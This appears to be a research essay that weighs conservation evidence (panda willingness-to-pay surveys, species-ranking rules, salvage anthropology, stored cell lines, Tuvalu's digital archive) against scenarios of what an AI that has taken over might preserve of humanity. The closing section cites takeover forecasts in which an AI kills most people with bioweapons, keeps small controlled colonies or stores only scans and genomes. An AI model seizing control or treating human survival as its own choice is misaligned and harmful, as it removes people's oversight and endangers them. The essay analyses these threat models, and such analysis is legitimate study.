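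A backup can also compete with habitat for money. *Spending limited resources on de-extinction could lead to net biodiversity loss* concludes that the losses from reviving extinct species would exceed the benefits if the same money could have gone to living ones. Private money may not meet that condition. An investor in Colossal might otherwise have bought shares in a software company, whereas a wildlife agency that pays for cloning probably has to cut something else.

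### The premise after the test

The first half of step 4, that people care a little about other species, is well supported. People spend some money on habitat, but they readily let farms, roads and mines replace it.

Societies spend much more on habitat than on storage and rank habitat higher in law. The claim that they settle for captive colonies and stored seeds is therefore mostly wrong as a description of what they pay for. There is so far little evidence that these backups have made the public willing to give up habitat. Societies do economise, but mainly by protecting places that few people want.

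Many threatened species are neither adequately protected in reserves nor kept in zoos. Tjaden-McClement and colleagues cite a figure that protected areas adequately covered only 21.7% of threatened species by 2019. Zoos held about one in seven threatened land vertebrate species. Even if no species belonged to both groups, roughly two thirds would have neither form of help. That fraction is only approximate, because the two counts cover different sets of species and leave out seed banks. Cheap storage could have covered many more of these species than it does, but people have mostly not paid for it.

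A more accurate premise would be that people who care a little protect wild habitat that nobody wants for something else, keep or store a small number of the species that live elsewhere, and do nothing effective for most of the rest. If an AI treated people this way, whether they lived freely, in captivity or not at all would depend largely on whether it wanted the places where they live.

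## What people who care about a species will pay for

Government budgets mix concern for wildlife with flood control, tourism and scenery, so they only roughly show what people want when they want a species to survive. Economists have tried to isolate that wish with surveys. Existence value is their term for the worth a person places on something existing, apart from any use of it. Someone in Ohio who will never see a wild panda, but would give five dollars to keep pandas in the world, places an existence value of at least five dollars on them. The survival of pandas has no market price, so researchers mostly rely on contingent valuation. They describe a plan in a questionnaire and ask about willingness to pay, which is the most the respondent would give up to see the plan happen.

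### Three prices for 500 pandas

Kontoleon and Swanson (2003), in *The Willingness to Pay for Property Rights for the Giant Panda*, used this method to test whether captivity satisfies people who want a species to continue. In 1998 they surveyed 305 tourists in China from OECD countries, most of them rich. They told them that three ways of keeping 500 giant pandas were equally likely to save the species, and asked how much the tourists would pay for each.

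| Plan for the 500 pandas | Mean bid | Share of the bid for natural habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Cages | $3.90 | 26% |
| Pens | $8.43 | 57% |
| Natural habitat | $14.86 | 100% |

The pandas' survival was the same in all three plans, so only the first $3.90 can be a payment for survival alone. The next $4.53 was for more room, and the last $6.43 was for a forest. Kontoleon and Swanson conclude that the tourists were paying largely for the panda's "naturalness".

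The share of tourists who offered nothing fell from 37% for cages to 7.5% for natural habitat, so at least 90 of the 305 would pay for wild pandas but not for caged ones. They resemble the third donor to the Ansel frog, who thought a frog in a tank was no longer worth saving. Most of the others put some value on caged pandas, but the average offer was still higher for habitat. If the means include the zeros, as they normally do, those who offered anything averaged about $6.20 for cages and $16.10 for habitat. These people counted a caged panda as preserved, but valued one in its natural habitat more than twice as much. The third step of the argument, in which an agent settles for whichever outcome counts as preservation and takes the fewest resources, does not describe them well.

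The higher bids might have been for the forest and its other wildlife rather than the pandas. As a check, the tourists were also asked what they would pay for the reserve without any assurance that its pandas would survive, and 95% bid nothing. They wanted pandas in a forest and would pay little for either alone. The check may somewhat understate what the forest was worth to them, though, because people may have refused to pay for a panda rescue plan that sounded likely to fail.

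Another weakness of the survey is that nobody actually had to pay. Kevin Boyle, in a 2010 foreword to an older book on such surveys, cites a review of 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones. The hypothetical payments were typically 35% higher. Correcting for an exaggeration of that size would cut the gap between cages and habitat from $10.96 to about $8. But such comparisons can only use goods that an experimenter can actually sell, so the error could be much larger for the survival of a species.

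The tourists also saw the cages and the forest side by side, so they could easily tell which answer was supposed to be higher. Some may have doubted the promise that every plan was equally safe and paid extra for the one they trusted. Part of the difference is probably sympathy for individual animals. Two fifths of the gap comes from the step from cages to pens, which can't be about wildness because a panda in a pen is still captive. Finally, these tourists had the money and curiosity to travel to China, and they were valuing an unusually well-loved endangered animal. A survey of people at home about a snail could have had very different results.

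### When habitat is worth its price

A preference for wild pandas saves habitat only if it brings in enough money to pay for the land. Suppose that 5 million visitors a year each paid the extra $10.96 that separates the bid for habitat from the bid for cages. That would raise $54.8 million a year. If the 500 pandas need a reserve of 200,000 hectares, the money comes to $274 a hectare, and habitat is the better choice wherever land costs less than that. In general, with *N* payers who each value habitat at *w* more than cages, and *A* hectares that cost *c* each per year, habitat wins when

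*N* × *w* > *A* × *c*.

| Number of payers | Extra money for habitat | Highest price per hectare at which habitat wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $54.8 million | $274 |
| 1.8 million | $19.7 million | $99 |
| 500,000 | $5.5 million | $27 |
| 5,000 | $54,800 | $0.27 |

If only 5,000 people were paying instead of 5 million, habitat would have to cost less than about 27 cents a hectare for them to choose it over cages. They would choose cages nearly everywhere, even though each of them cares about pandas just as much. The number of payers matters so much because existence value is shared. A million people can all be glad that the same wild pandas exist without using them up, so the amounts they would pay add up, while the cost of the forest stays the same.

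Real land costs fall within the table's range. *The Value of Ecosystem Services from Giant Panda Reserves* (Wei, Costanza and colleagues, 2018) puts the cost of maintaining China's current panda habitat at $255 million a year for 2.58 million hectares, or about $99 a hectare. At that cost, 1.8 million visitors would be enough to make a 200,000-hectare reserve worthwhile. The estimate covers conservation work and staff, so land that a logging company badly wanted could cost far more. The same 5 million visitors could cover only about a fifth of the cost of all 2.58 million hectares, but they bid for 500 pandas, and those forests hold several times as many.

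The calculation so far ignores the cost of the cages. If keeping one captive panda costs $20,000 a year (an invented figure), keeping 500 costs $10 million. A reserve saves that money, which raises the highest acceptable land price by $50 a hectare. Including the cost of cages also changes the result for small groups. At $3.90 each, 5,000 people would raise $19,500, not quite enough to keep one panda. They would choose cages only if somebody else paid the keepers, and without that help the pandas would get neither cages nor a forest.

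So the outcome depends on what people care about, how many of them care and what the land costs. If the tourists had cared only that the species survived, *w* would have been zero, and captivity would have been cheaper wherever land cost more than the $50 a hectare saved by not keeping pandas captive, however many people paid. An AI's choice would also depend on what it cared about, and calling its concern "weak" doesn't specify whether it values only human survival or also how humans live.

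### Who funded the cages

Kontoleon and Swanson saw that conservation agencies were funding captive breeding, which didn't match these preferences. If tourists would pay almost four times as much for pandas in the wild as for pandas in cages, an agency that spends its money on cages is funding the option its supporters want least.

One likely reason for the gap is that captive pandas are easier to charge for. A zoo can sell tickets to see a panda, but nobody can charge admission to a whole mountain range, and visitors to the reserves hardly ever see one. Wei and colleagues report that foreign zoos pay China $1 million a year to borrow a pair for ten years. Someone who likes the thought of wild pandas gets the same pleasure whether or not they contribute, so they may leave others to pay. The "property rights" in the panda study's title are a proposed solution, in which people abroad would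 pay for rights over the land that pandas need. Without such a scheme, the money goes to captivity even if most people who care would rather it went to the forest. Spending on captive animals is therefore poor evidence of what their supporters consider sufficient.

Some of the rent zoos pay for pandas funds conservation in the wild. The US Fish and Wildlife Service requires that 80% of what American zoos pay go to conserving pandas in their habitat. At $99 a hectare, the $800,000 from one pair would maintain about 8,000 hectares of forest.

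Wild pandas have done well since the survey, and China has greatly expanded their reserves. Wei and colleagues give the results of four national surveys:

| National survey | Wild pandas | Area of panda reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 2,459 | 9,347 km² |
| 1990 | 1,112 | 10,028 km² |
| 2000 | 1,596 | 22,267 km² |
| 2010 | 1,864 | 33,118 km² |

The Red List has since moved the panda from Endangered to Vulnerable, and by 2018 the central government had approved a Giant Panda National Park meant to cover most of the remaining habitat and connect isolated panda populations. But in 2010 there were still fewer pandas than in 1980, the 67 reserves covered only 55% of suitable habitat, and satellite images suggest that habitat grew less than the official surveys imply.

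China thus paid for the option the tourists preferred, though probably not because they preferred it. Wei and colleagues value the benefits of the reserves at $2.6 billion a year, about ten times their cost. Of that, $1.9 billion comes from the forests, which hold soil in place, regulate water and supply firewood and grazing, so even a government that didn't care about pandas would have had reasons to keep them.

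### Noah's ranking

The tourists had one species to think about. An agency has hundreds and cannot afford them all. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, proposed a rule for choosing among them. Noah has an ark too small for every species and wants to fill it with the best possible set. Weitzman showed that he will come close if he gives each species a score

*R* = (*D* + *U*) × Δ*P* / *C*

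and takes them aboard in order until the space, or the budget, runs out. *D* is the species' distinctiveness, which is high if it has no close relatives. *U* is the direct value that people get from it. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) gives the examples of pandas, which are cute, and goats, which are useful. Δ*P* is how much a project would raise the species' chance of survival, and *C* is what the project costs. The score is the expected benefit per dollar.

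Suppose Noah has $5 million a year and three candidates, with invented values:

| Species | *D* | *U* | Δ*P* | *C* (million dollars) | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansel frog, protected valley | 40 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 45 |
| An owl with a near-identical relative | 2 | 40 | 0.3 | 4 | 3.15 |
| A popular bear in little danger | 10 | 60 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.4 |

Noah pays for the frog's valley, then for the owl, and has $100,000 left for the bear. The bear has the highest combined value, 70 against the frog's 45, but a dollar spent on it changes very little.

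*Conservation Priorities when Species Interact* (Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier, 2014) explains that, if each further gain in safety costs the same, the best policy is to fully protect some species, partly protect at most one, and leave the rest unprotected. When species share genes, splitting the money between them can preserve fewer genes. Suppose two related species have 100 genes each, 80 of them shared, and there is enough money either to make one species safe or to give each an even chance of survival. Making one safe preserves 100 genes for certain. Splitting the money preserves an average of 80, made up of 20 of the 40 unshared genes and 60 of the 80 shared ones, which are lost only if both species die out. In practice, the last few percentage points of safety can cost much more than the first, as they do for Australia's threatened birds, and then it can make sense to help more species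 a little.

The formula doesn't depend on where the species lives. Suppose the zoo colony of Ansel frogs, at $120,000 a year, would save the species as surely as protecting the valley would. The colony's score is 45 × 0.9 / 0.12, or about 338, and protecting the valley as well would add nothing. Noah, who is the agent in the third step of the argument, would therefore put the frogs in tanks. Courtois and colleagues also say that the rule suits gene banks and zoos better than wild habitats, but their reason is that it ignores how species affect one another. In a forest, protecting a prey animal can also save its predator.

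The panda survey suggests correcting the calculation so that a species' value depends on how it lives. Suppose a frog in a tank is worth 60% as much as one in its valley. Moving from the colony to the valley then adds 45 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 16.2 units of value for an extra $780,000, or about 21 per million dollars. The owl yields only 3.15 per million, so Noah should pay for the frog's valley before he spends anything on the owl. If there were more cheap, distinctive species to save, he would have to save them before paying for the valley. Tight budgets push even a Noah who dislikes cages towards using them, because money spent on a better life for one species could have saved another.

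### What American money followed

Metrick and Weitzman (1996), in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, tested which features of a species predicted whether the US government protected it and how much it spent. The "visceral" features, physical size and how far people regard the animal as a higher form of life, mattered much more than the "scientific" ones, the danger of extinction and whether the species had close relatives. A working-paper version of the study also found that governments spent more on animals at lower risk than on those at higher risk.

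Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999) reports that from 1989 to 1991 state and local governments spent $12.6 million on the grizzly bear, which was in little danger as a species because large populations live in Alaska and Canada. The sand skink, a small Florida lizard with no other species in its genus, was losing its habitat to roads and houses but received less than $10,000. The northern spotted owl, a subspecies whose very close relatives were fairly safe, received $26.4 million. In Noah's formula, only a huge *U* could justify the money for the bear. Metrick and Weitzman thought that this spending might reflect what people really want, in which case people should admit it. Their 1998 article, *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation*, describes the core problem as the "fuzziness of the objective function", meaning that nobody has settled what conservation is supposed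 to maximise.

In *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, Moore, Stokes and colleagues repeated the exercise with spending from 1993 to 2016 and added plants and invertebrates, which the original study had left out. They found somewhat better priorities than the original study had. Endangered species are much more likely to get legal protection than secure ones, and each step up the government's three-point scale of threat goes with about 15% more spending. There is no longer a clear preference for mammals and birds over reptiles, amphibians and fish, but there is a very strong one for animals with backbones. They estimate that protecting a listed bird species costs the public $108 million over a century in present value, compared with $3.5 million for a listed plant species.

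Affection doesn't explain all of this spending. Chinook salmon and steelhead trout, which people catch and sell, received 32% of the money. Species whose protection conflicts with economic development also received about 30% more than others, perhaps because such disputes create work for officials. Fame, measured roughly by how often a species' name appears in books, had only a tiny effect. Still, it would be hard to explain the neglect of plants if people mainly wanted to prevent extinctions. The panda is therefore close to a best case, since many people will pay for a large, furry animal to live in a forest. The sand skink's supporters probably could not have paid even to keep it in a cage.

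### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Moore and colleagues also compared government spending on 36 protected species with what people say they would pay for them. For the great majority, the stated amount was larger than the government's direct spending, often 10 to 100 times as large. Governments may be badly underspending, or it may be a mistake to add up survey answers about individual species. A household that offered $15 a year for each of the roughly 1,600 species under federal protection would owe about $24,000 a year. Wei and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that pandas are worth $5 billion a year to the world's people, which is similarly odd because it exceeds the estimated cost of reducing the extinction risk of every threatened species.

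Answers like these would make sense if people were paying to express concern and took little notice of what their money would achieve. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) tested this with shoppers at two malls in Atlanta. The questionnaire described waterfowl that die when they land in ponds of waste oil, and asked how much the shopper's household would pay each year, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with netting. Each shopper received one of three versions at random, which differed only in the number of birds the nets would save.

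| Birds saved each year | Share of the region's birds, as described | Mean bid | Median bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | about 2% | $88 | $25 |

The mean bid was only 10% higher for a hundred times as many birds, and that difference could easily be chance. The answers varied so much that the true increase might have been as high as about 45%, but even that is far smaller than the hundredfold increase in birds. A parallel experiment on oil spills gave similar results. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had suggested the problem some years earlier. He and Jack Knetsch later argued that people in such surveys are buying moral satisfaction, and that they get about as much of it from one good cause as from another.

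Exxon paid for the study after its tanker, the Exxon Valdez, spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska, and the company stood to save money if courts distrusted such surveys. Desvousges has written that he expected the survey to pass the test, and Boyle, who also worked on it, says Exxon did not influence the design. The result still influenced an expert panel set up by the US government, which later required any survey of this kind to show that bids respond to the size of the harm.

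However, the birds are an awkward test of existence value because no species was at stake. The region had 8.5 million migratory waterfowl, and a shopper who wanted them to go on existing could reasonably think that losing 2% made no more difference than losing a fraction of 1%. Each shopper also saw only one number, and a person asked to value 20,000 birds may have no idea whether that is a lot.

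The economist Richard Carson made the main reply in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). He accepts that surveys can produce similar bids for different amounts, but blames vague descriptions and careless interviewing. He rejects the claim that people are generally insensitive to scale, citing more than 30 tests that, like the bird study, asked separate groups about different amounts. In Kahneman's best-known example, people in Toronto would supposedly pay "only slightly" more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. Carson rechecked it and found that Kahneman's graph showed a difference of about 50%.

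It can also be sensible to offer the same amount to save more species. Carson imagines a survey that offers one group a reserve to save five endangered species and another group the same reserve to save two. The second group may well reason that the reserve will save all five anyway, and offer as much as the first. Economic theory requires only that people not pay less for more of a good thing, so they need not pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many birds.

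Researchers still disagree about whether bids respond to scale. Boyle wrote in 2010 that this remained difficult to establish, and that people respond more to scale when they see several options together, though their bids may then be more inflated. Whitehead (2024) was still arguing with Desvousges and two co-authors about a test of whether bids for the parts of a programme add up to the bid for the whole.

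Carson's evidence is enough to reject the claim that numbers never matter. But bidding 50% more for all of a province's lakes than for some of them is still a weak response to scale, and nothing here suggests that people's concern grows in proportion to the number of animals. Someone who funds a species out of this kind of concern gives its keepers little reason to maintain a large population once a modest one seems secure.

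Tourists bid almost four times as much for pandas in a forest as for pandas in cages, while shoppers' bids barely changed when the number of birds saved rose a hundredfold. These results don't establish that people care about how animals live and hardly at all about how many there are, because the tourists could compare their options and the shoppers could not. A much better test would ask the same people to bid on 500 caged pandas, 50,000 caged pandas and 500 wild ones.

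## Storing records and samples of human cultures and peoples

People have also stored records and samples of other people, usually because they expected a culture or a population to disappear. These cases are closer than any seed bank to an AI keeping brain scans of humans. Unlike animals, the people recorded, or their descendants, can say what they think of being recorded and stored, and they often have.

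### Salvage anthropology and Ishi

In the late nineteenth century, anthropologists and linguists set out to record Indigenous cultures they believed were about to vanish. They wrote down stories and grammars, recorded songs, and shipped tools, clothing and images to museums. They collected millions of objects, according to UMass Amherst's description of Samuel Redman's history of the practice. The anthropologist Jacob Gruber named this work "salvage" in 1970. History of Anthropology Review's *Faustian Bargains* quotes Gruber's view that early ethnographers felt a moral duty to preserve what was about to be destroyed, but not to stop the destruction. Some of them opposed colonialism or racism, yet they took the loss for granted. Adolf Bastian, who ran Berlin's ethnological museum, collected so much that its warehouses overflowed, and most of the collection has never been displayed.

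Ishi is the best-known American case. His people, the Yahi, were a branch of the Yana of northern California and numbered several hundred at the time of the Gold Rush. Massacres and disease killed most of them, and by 1870 fewer than two dozen were left, in hiding. In 1911 Ishi walked into Oroville, apparently starving. The sheriff arrested him and later turned him over to Alfred Kroeber and Thomas Waterman, anthropologists at the University of California. They called him Ishi, the Yana word for "man", because he followed custom and never told them his own name.

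Ishi spent the rest of his life at the university's museum in San Francisco. UCSF's *National Archive Adds Recordings of the "Last" Yahi, Ishi* (2011) reports that he recorded nearly six hours of songs and stories on 148 wax cylinders, and that hundreds of visitors came each weekend to watch him make arrows. In records from the time, the historian Nancy Rockafellar found much mutual respect between him and the scientists. Waterman also called him a "good exhibit for the public" (quoted in *Kroeber Hall and Berkeley Anthropology*).

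When Ishi was dying of tuberculosis in 1916, Kroeber was in New York. He wrote to a colleague that if anyone mentioned the interests of science, "science can go to hell". The letter arrived after doctors had performed an autopsy and removed Ishi's brain. Months later, Kroeber himself offered the brain to the Smithsonian Institution, which put it in storage and forgot about it. His affection for Ishi was probably real, but he treated the brain as a specimen once somebody else had removed it.

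Native Californians began a campaign in the 1990s to bring Ishi's remains home, and in 1999 researchers traced his brain to a Smithsonian storage facility. The museum at first refused to hand it over, and had difficulty finding a culturally related tribe. The Los Angeles Times' *Museum Refuses to Give Ishi’s Brain to Indians* quotes a furious critic of this difficulty, who pointed out that Americans had wiped the Yahi out. California's legislature scheduled a hearing, a US senator wrote to the museum, and within months the museum agreed to return the brain. In 2000 about a dozen people from the Redding Rancheria and the Pit River Tribe collected it, according to ICT's *Spirit of Ishi finally free to join ancestors*. They buried it with his ashes at a secret place in Deer Creek Canyon.

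Predicting that a people would vanish could also harm those who were still there. Kroeber declared the Ohlone of the San Francisco Bay area culturally extinct, which Brennan calls an error. His statement was among the factors that kept the Ohlone from winning federal recognition as a tribe, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *The real way UC Berkeley can make up for disrespect* (2021). The editorial also credits him with fighting beliefs in white superiority and preserving Native songs and speech. When Berkeley took his name off its anthropology building in 2021, a colleague objected in the HOAN Newsletter (2021) that the case against him left out some points and simplified others.

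### The Human Genome Diversity Project

In January 1990 five scientists proposed preserving cells as salvage anthropologists had preserved songs. In an open letter, which M. H. Crawford reprinted in an editorial called *The Human Genome Project*, they called for a bank of cells and DNA from small, often politically weak populations that larger groups were absorbing. In 1991 one of the five, Allan Wilson, and four others, including the geneticists Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Mary-Claire King, urged colleagues to seize a "vanishing opportunity". This second appeal led to the Human Genome Diversity Project.

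Planners at a 1992 workshop proposed sampling 25 people from each of 400 populations, out of about 5,000 that they counted by language. They hoped for $25 million over five years, or $2,500 per person sampled. Laboratories would infect white blood cells from each donor with a virus that makes the cells keep dividing, so that one blood sample could supply DNA indefinitely. The planners wanted to study migration, evolution and disease, and claimed only that a cell line preserved a record of a people's genes.

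The report from a second workshop called disappearing populations "isolates of historical interest". The activist group RAFI objected to the phrase, replying that these people were very much alive. In December 1993 Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor working on the project's ethics, flew to Guatemala to answer questions from the World Council of Indigenous Peoples. In an interview with Ramachandran and Rosenberg (2026), *Reflections on the Human Genome Diversity Project*, Greely recalls that the council concluded it was a "vampire project".

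Debra Harry, a Paiute activist from Nevada, made the central objection in *The Human Genome Diversity Project*. She asked why scientists were so interested in saving the genes of Indigenous people and not the people themselves. She also feared that outsiders would patent the samples, and that theories about ancient migrations would be used against Indigenous land claims. In February 1995, organisations from Alaska to Bolivia signed the *Declaration of Indigenous Peoples of the Western Hemisphere*, which demanded a halt to all collecting and asked that the effort and money go towards better living conditions for Indigenous peoples.

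The organisers replied that they would sample only willing groups, that their rules would be stricter than those of the scattered collecting that would continue anyway, and that no drug company was paying for the project. Asked about peoples losing their land, Marc Feldman, one of the planners, told Gutin in *End of the Rainbow* that if Malaysia's government sold the Negrito people's forest to timber companies, the project could do little about it: "We're scientists, not politicians." John Moore, an anthropologist on the committee, called it ludicrous to suggest that the organisers could be indifferent to the destruction of what most interested them.

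Feldman was right that geneticists could not have stopped the loggers, and $25 million would not have bought much forest. But his answer puts the project in the position Gruber described, recording what others destroy. It also doesn't answer Harry's question about priorities, since the scientists were asking for money to store cells from the same governments that decided what happened to the land.

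The objections changed the plan. Greely and his colleagues wrote a protocol that required consent from the group, normally through its tribal government, as well as from each donor. Some people within the project thought this too restrictive, and its international committee never adopted the rule. The North American committee adopted it but then collected no samples. The project received less than $1 million from the US government. Its organisers, who are not neutral witnesses, put much of the blame on the National Institutes of Health, which they believed was protecting its own, far larger genome project. Indigenous opposition was therefore probably not the only cause.

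A smaller version of the project survived. Laboratories pooled cell lines that they already had, and in 2002 the project announced a collection at CEPH, a genetics research centre in Paris. CEPH lists 1,063 cell lines from 1,050 people in 52 populations, about a tenth as many people as originally planned. It sends DNA, but not living cells, to academic laboratories, and more than 120 researchers have received some. The collection has been very useful to science, but it records only each donor's sex, population and place of origin. CEPH says that all donors gave consent that was appropriate "for the time and place", a looser standard than Greely's protocol.

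Opposition helped prevent a new round of collecting, but freezers still held samples collected earlier. Harry had warned that samples would be very hard to recover once they had left people's bodies.

### Recording a language and speaking it again

Ishi's recordings are still at Berkeley, but nobody speaks Yahi. Six hours of one man's voice cannot cover a whole language, and no Yahi community was left to learn it.

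In the 1920s, around the time Kroeber declared the Ohlone extinct, the linguist John Peabody Harrington was writing down one of their languages, Chochenyo, with its last fluent speakers, who died in the following decade. His notes on this and many other languages fill nearly 700 feet of shelves in Washington, and most remain unpublished. In the early 2000s, with help from Berkeley linguists, members of the Muwekma Ohlone Tribe began using Harrington's notes to learn and teach Chochenyo again.

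The main records of the Wampanoag language of Massachusetts were a Bible that the missionary John Eliot printed in 1663 to convert the Wampanoag, and the letters and deeds that Wampanoag people wrote after learning to read. There were no field notes like Harrington's. Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Wampanoag woman who trained as a linguist, used these records to reconstruct the language in the 1990s and brought up her daughter to speak it, more than a century after the last fluent speakers had died. So people can use a record to revive a language even if whoever made it had a quite different purpose. But both revivals also needed descendants who wanted the language back, just as cloning Willa needed living ferrets.

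Storing records of a language again costs less than keeping the language in use. The White House Council on Native American Affairs' *10-Year National Plan on Native Language Revitalization* (2024) says that people speak about 167 Native languages in the United States, and cites estimates that fewer than 20 may still be in use by 2050 if Congress does not act. Its proposals include 100 immersion schools, 100 nurseries that use a Native language and 10,000 trained teachers. The last column of the table below shows each sum divided by the number of languages it is meant for.

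| Spending on Native languages | Amount a year | Average per language |
|---|---|---|
| Federal grants, 2024 | $41.5 million | about $250,000 |
| Cherokee Nation, on Cherokee alone | about $20 million | about $20 million |
| Federal plan for 2025 to 2035 | $1.5 billion | about $9 million |

The Cherokee figure comes from Anadisgoi's *Cherokee language preservation moving forward*. Suppose, as an invented example, that documenting a language takes three years and a total of $300,000. Under the plan, spending on the average language would be 30 times that total every year for a decade. Most of the money would pay for people's time, because a child learns to speak from other speakers and not from an archive. The plan did not guarantee any money, which only Congress could provide.

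A government can let people speak their own language at almost no cost, whereas protecting a forested valley means giving up a mine. Yet between 1871 and 1969, the United States spent at least $23.3 billion in today's money on boarding schools and other policies meant to assimilate Native Americans. That is more than the $16.7 billion proposed in the plan to undo part of the damage. Some languages would have declined anyway, since English was more useful for finding work. Even so, while the languages had plenty of speakers, letting people keep speaking them was both the fullest and the cheapest way to preserve them.

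### Abu Simbel and Tuvalu

Two attempts to save places from rising water show that the amount spent on preservation can be a poor guide to who benefits. Egypt's new dam at Aswan was about to flood the temples of Abu Simbel, which Ramesses II had cut into a cliff above the Nile more than 3,000 years earlier. Between 1964 and 1968, engineers sawed the temples into more than a thousand blocks and reassembled them about 65 metres higher, against artificial hills. The work cost about $40 million at the time, and roughly fifty countries contributed. Visitors can still walk through the original stonework at its new site.

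The same lake flooded the land of the Nubians, who had lived along that part of the river for thousands of years. Egypt and Sudan moved about 100,000 of them to new settlements, many far from their old homes. Residents of Wadi Halfa in Sudan demonstrated against the move in 1960, and some refused to leave and rebuilt their houses higher up as the water rose. Egyptian Nubians have asked for decades to return to the lakeshore. Egypt's 2014 constitution promised to bring them back to their original areas within ten years, but the deadline passed without a general return. The people who paid for the international campaign were generous, but they mostly valued the monuments.

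Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 12,000 people, may lose much of its land to the sea. In 2022 its minister Simon Kofe announced that the country would become the first "digital nation". According to Global Voices' *Tuvalu aims to become a ‘Digital Nation’ amid rising sea levels* (2026), the plan consists of a three-dimensional scan of all 124 islands and islets, an online archive of important objects and stories, and government services that citizens could use from anywhere. Scanning an island takes cameras and computer storage, which must cost far less than defending it from the sea.

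A scan can preserve the shape of a beach but not the fishing people do there. James Ellsmoor, who runs an organisation for island communities, warns in PreventionWeb's *Tuvalu preserves history online as rising seas threaten existence* that Tuvalu's digital copy may lose parts of the culture "rooted in physical space and social interaction". Portside's *Facing Extinction, Tuvalu Considers the Digital Clone of a Country* gives an example from Lily Teafa, who grew up in Tuvalu and remembers her uncles coming home with a big catch to share with the neighbours.

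Unlike Ishi or the donors of the Paris cell lines, the Tuvaluans are making the record themselves, for their own purpose. The government hopes a permanent copy of its territory will help it remain a state in international law even if the land is lost. That would also strengthen its claim to the surrounding ocean, where foreign fleets pay to fish. Kofe has described the copy as a way to keep land, ocean and culture safe "no matter what happens in the physical world", but Tuvalu has also been building new land in its capital. Pedro and Marinaccio (2026), in *Hope in Tuvalu’s climate change response*, object to news reports that treat everything the country does as a story of loss.

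### When objections worked

Unlike frogs and pandas, which have no say in how people keep them, the people in these cases could withhold things, as Ishi did with his name, or find allies and demand a different arrangement. How much they achieved depended a lot on what the other side needed from them.

Two patent disputes in the 1990s show the difference. In 1993 the US government applied for a patent on a cell line from a Guaymi woman in Panama, whose blood interested researchers studying AIDS and leukaemia. The Guaymi General Congress and others protested, and the government withdrew the application that November. It had filed similar claims on cells from people in the Solomon Islands, whose government asked it to drop the claims and return the samples. According to Harry, the US commerce secretary refused, saying that the source of cells made no difference under patent law. Because the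 Americans already had the cells, the islands' government could put pressure on them only through embarrassment.

Researchers who still had to collect their samples were easier to influence. The Diversity Project depended on people agreeing to give samples and on public funding that a scandal could endanger, so its organisers offered groups a veto. Ishi's relatives had nothing to offer the Smithsonian, but they had the support of state politicians and a federal law on returning remains. The museum has returned about 6,300 sets of remains to tribes under that law since 1991, according to The Hoya.

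Under a treaty signed in 2023, Australia offers 280 Tuvaluans a year permanent residence, without requiring a reason, and recognises that Tuvalu will remain a state however rising seas affect its land. In exchange, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before it makes a security pact with any other country. Australia wanted this concession because China was seeking influence in the Pacific. At 280 people a year, the present population would take about 43 years to leave, and Tuvaluans who want to stay can do so for as long as there is land to live on.

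## What an AI could keep of humanity, and at what price

Tuvalu could bargain with Australia because Australia wanted something from it. An AI that had taken over the world would probably want nothing that people could offer, so what remained of humanity would depend on what the AI chose to keep. The outcomes writers have described range from an untouched planet to a computer file, and most have a close counterpart in conservation.

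### From a whole planet to a file of genomes

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on deaths from an AI takeover, has guessed at the resources that some ways of preserving humanity would require. He gives his guesses as shares of all the resources that AIs could eventually reach, including those in other galaxies.

| What the AI keeps | Counterpart in conservation | Greenblatt's guess at the price |
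|---|---|---|
| Earth, left alone | The Ansel frog's protected valley | Probably under 1 part in 10⁹ |
| People in shelters on a wrecked Earth | Catching every surviving condor | Less than Earth |
| A few thousand people, with controlled births | A zoo colony with a studbook | None |
| Brain scans | Frozen cells | Perhaps 1 part in 10¹² |
| Genomes and archives | A seed bank and a museum's recordings | None |

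This order is only rough. Scanning eight billion brains might well cost more than keeping a few thousand people alive, just as keeping a large zoo colony can cost more than protecting a small valley.

An AI could leave Earth alone by building most of its industry elsewhere in the solar system. Greenblatt suggests that it could instead shelter people by expanding on Earth at full speed until it had enough factories to build the shelters, pausing while it moved everyone in, and then resuming its expansion. Biologists caught the last condors to release their descendants, but people in the shelters might have no habitable land to return to after the AI's expansion.

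The best-known version of the small colony is "Zookeeper", one of twelve possible futures in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it as a future in which an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate, but gives no number. In the LessWrong argument for keeping only a small, genetically viable group, the number is a few thousand, on the grounds that conserving the three-toed sloth doesn't require a billion sloths. The group could live in a space station, where the AI could turn off the life support if they caused trouble. A few thousand is far more than the sixty people who would meet the zoo rule for a century.

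*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a story with two endings. In the darker one, an AI called Consensus-1 finds in mid-2030 that people are in the way of its factories and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". Only the scans and genomes of humans, other animals and plants survive from the earlier world. The AI has almost no concern for what people want, so the scans are poor evidence that it weakly prefers humans to continue. It behaves more like the museum collectors who recorded cultures they expected to vanish, although it also kills the people it records.

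The plan that needs the fewest resources appears in a comment, apparently by Vladimir Nesov, below his essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. According to the comment, a stingy enough AI could skip the scans and restart humanity later from genetic data. AIs pretending to be humans would form the first society, presumably to bring up the children, and the culture would come from internet archives. Everyone now alive would die. Cloning the ferrets required living females to carry them, and reviving the Wampanoag language required descendants who wanted it back. This plan would replace both with machines, which nobody knows how to do.

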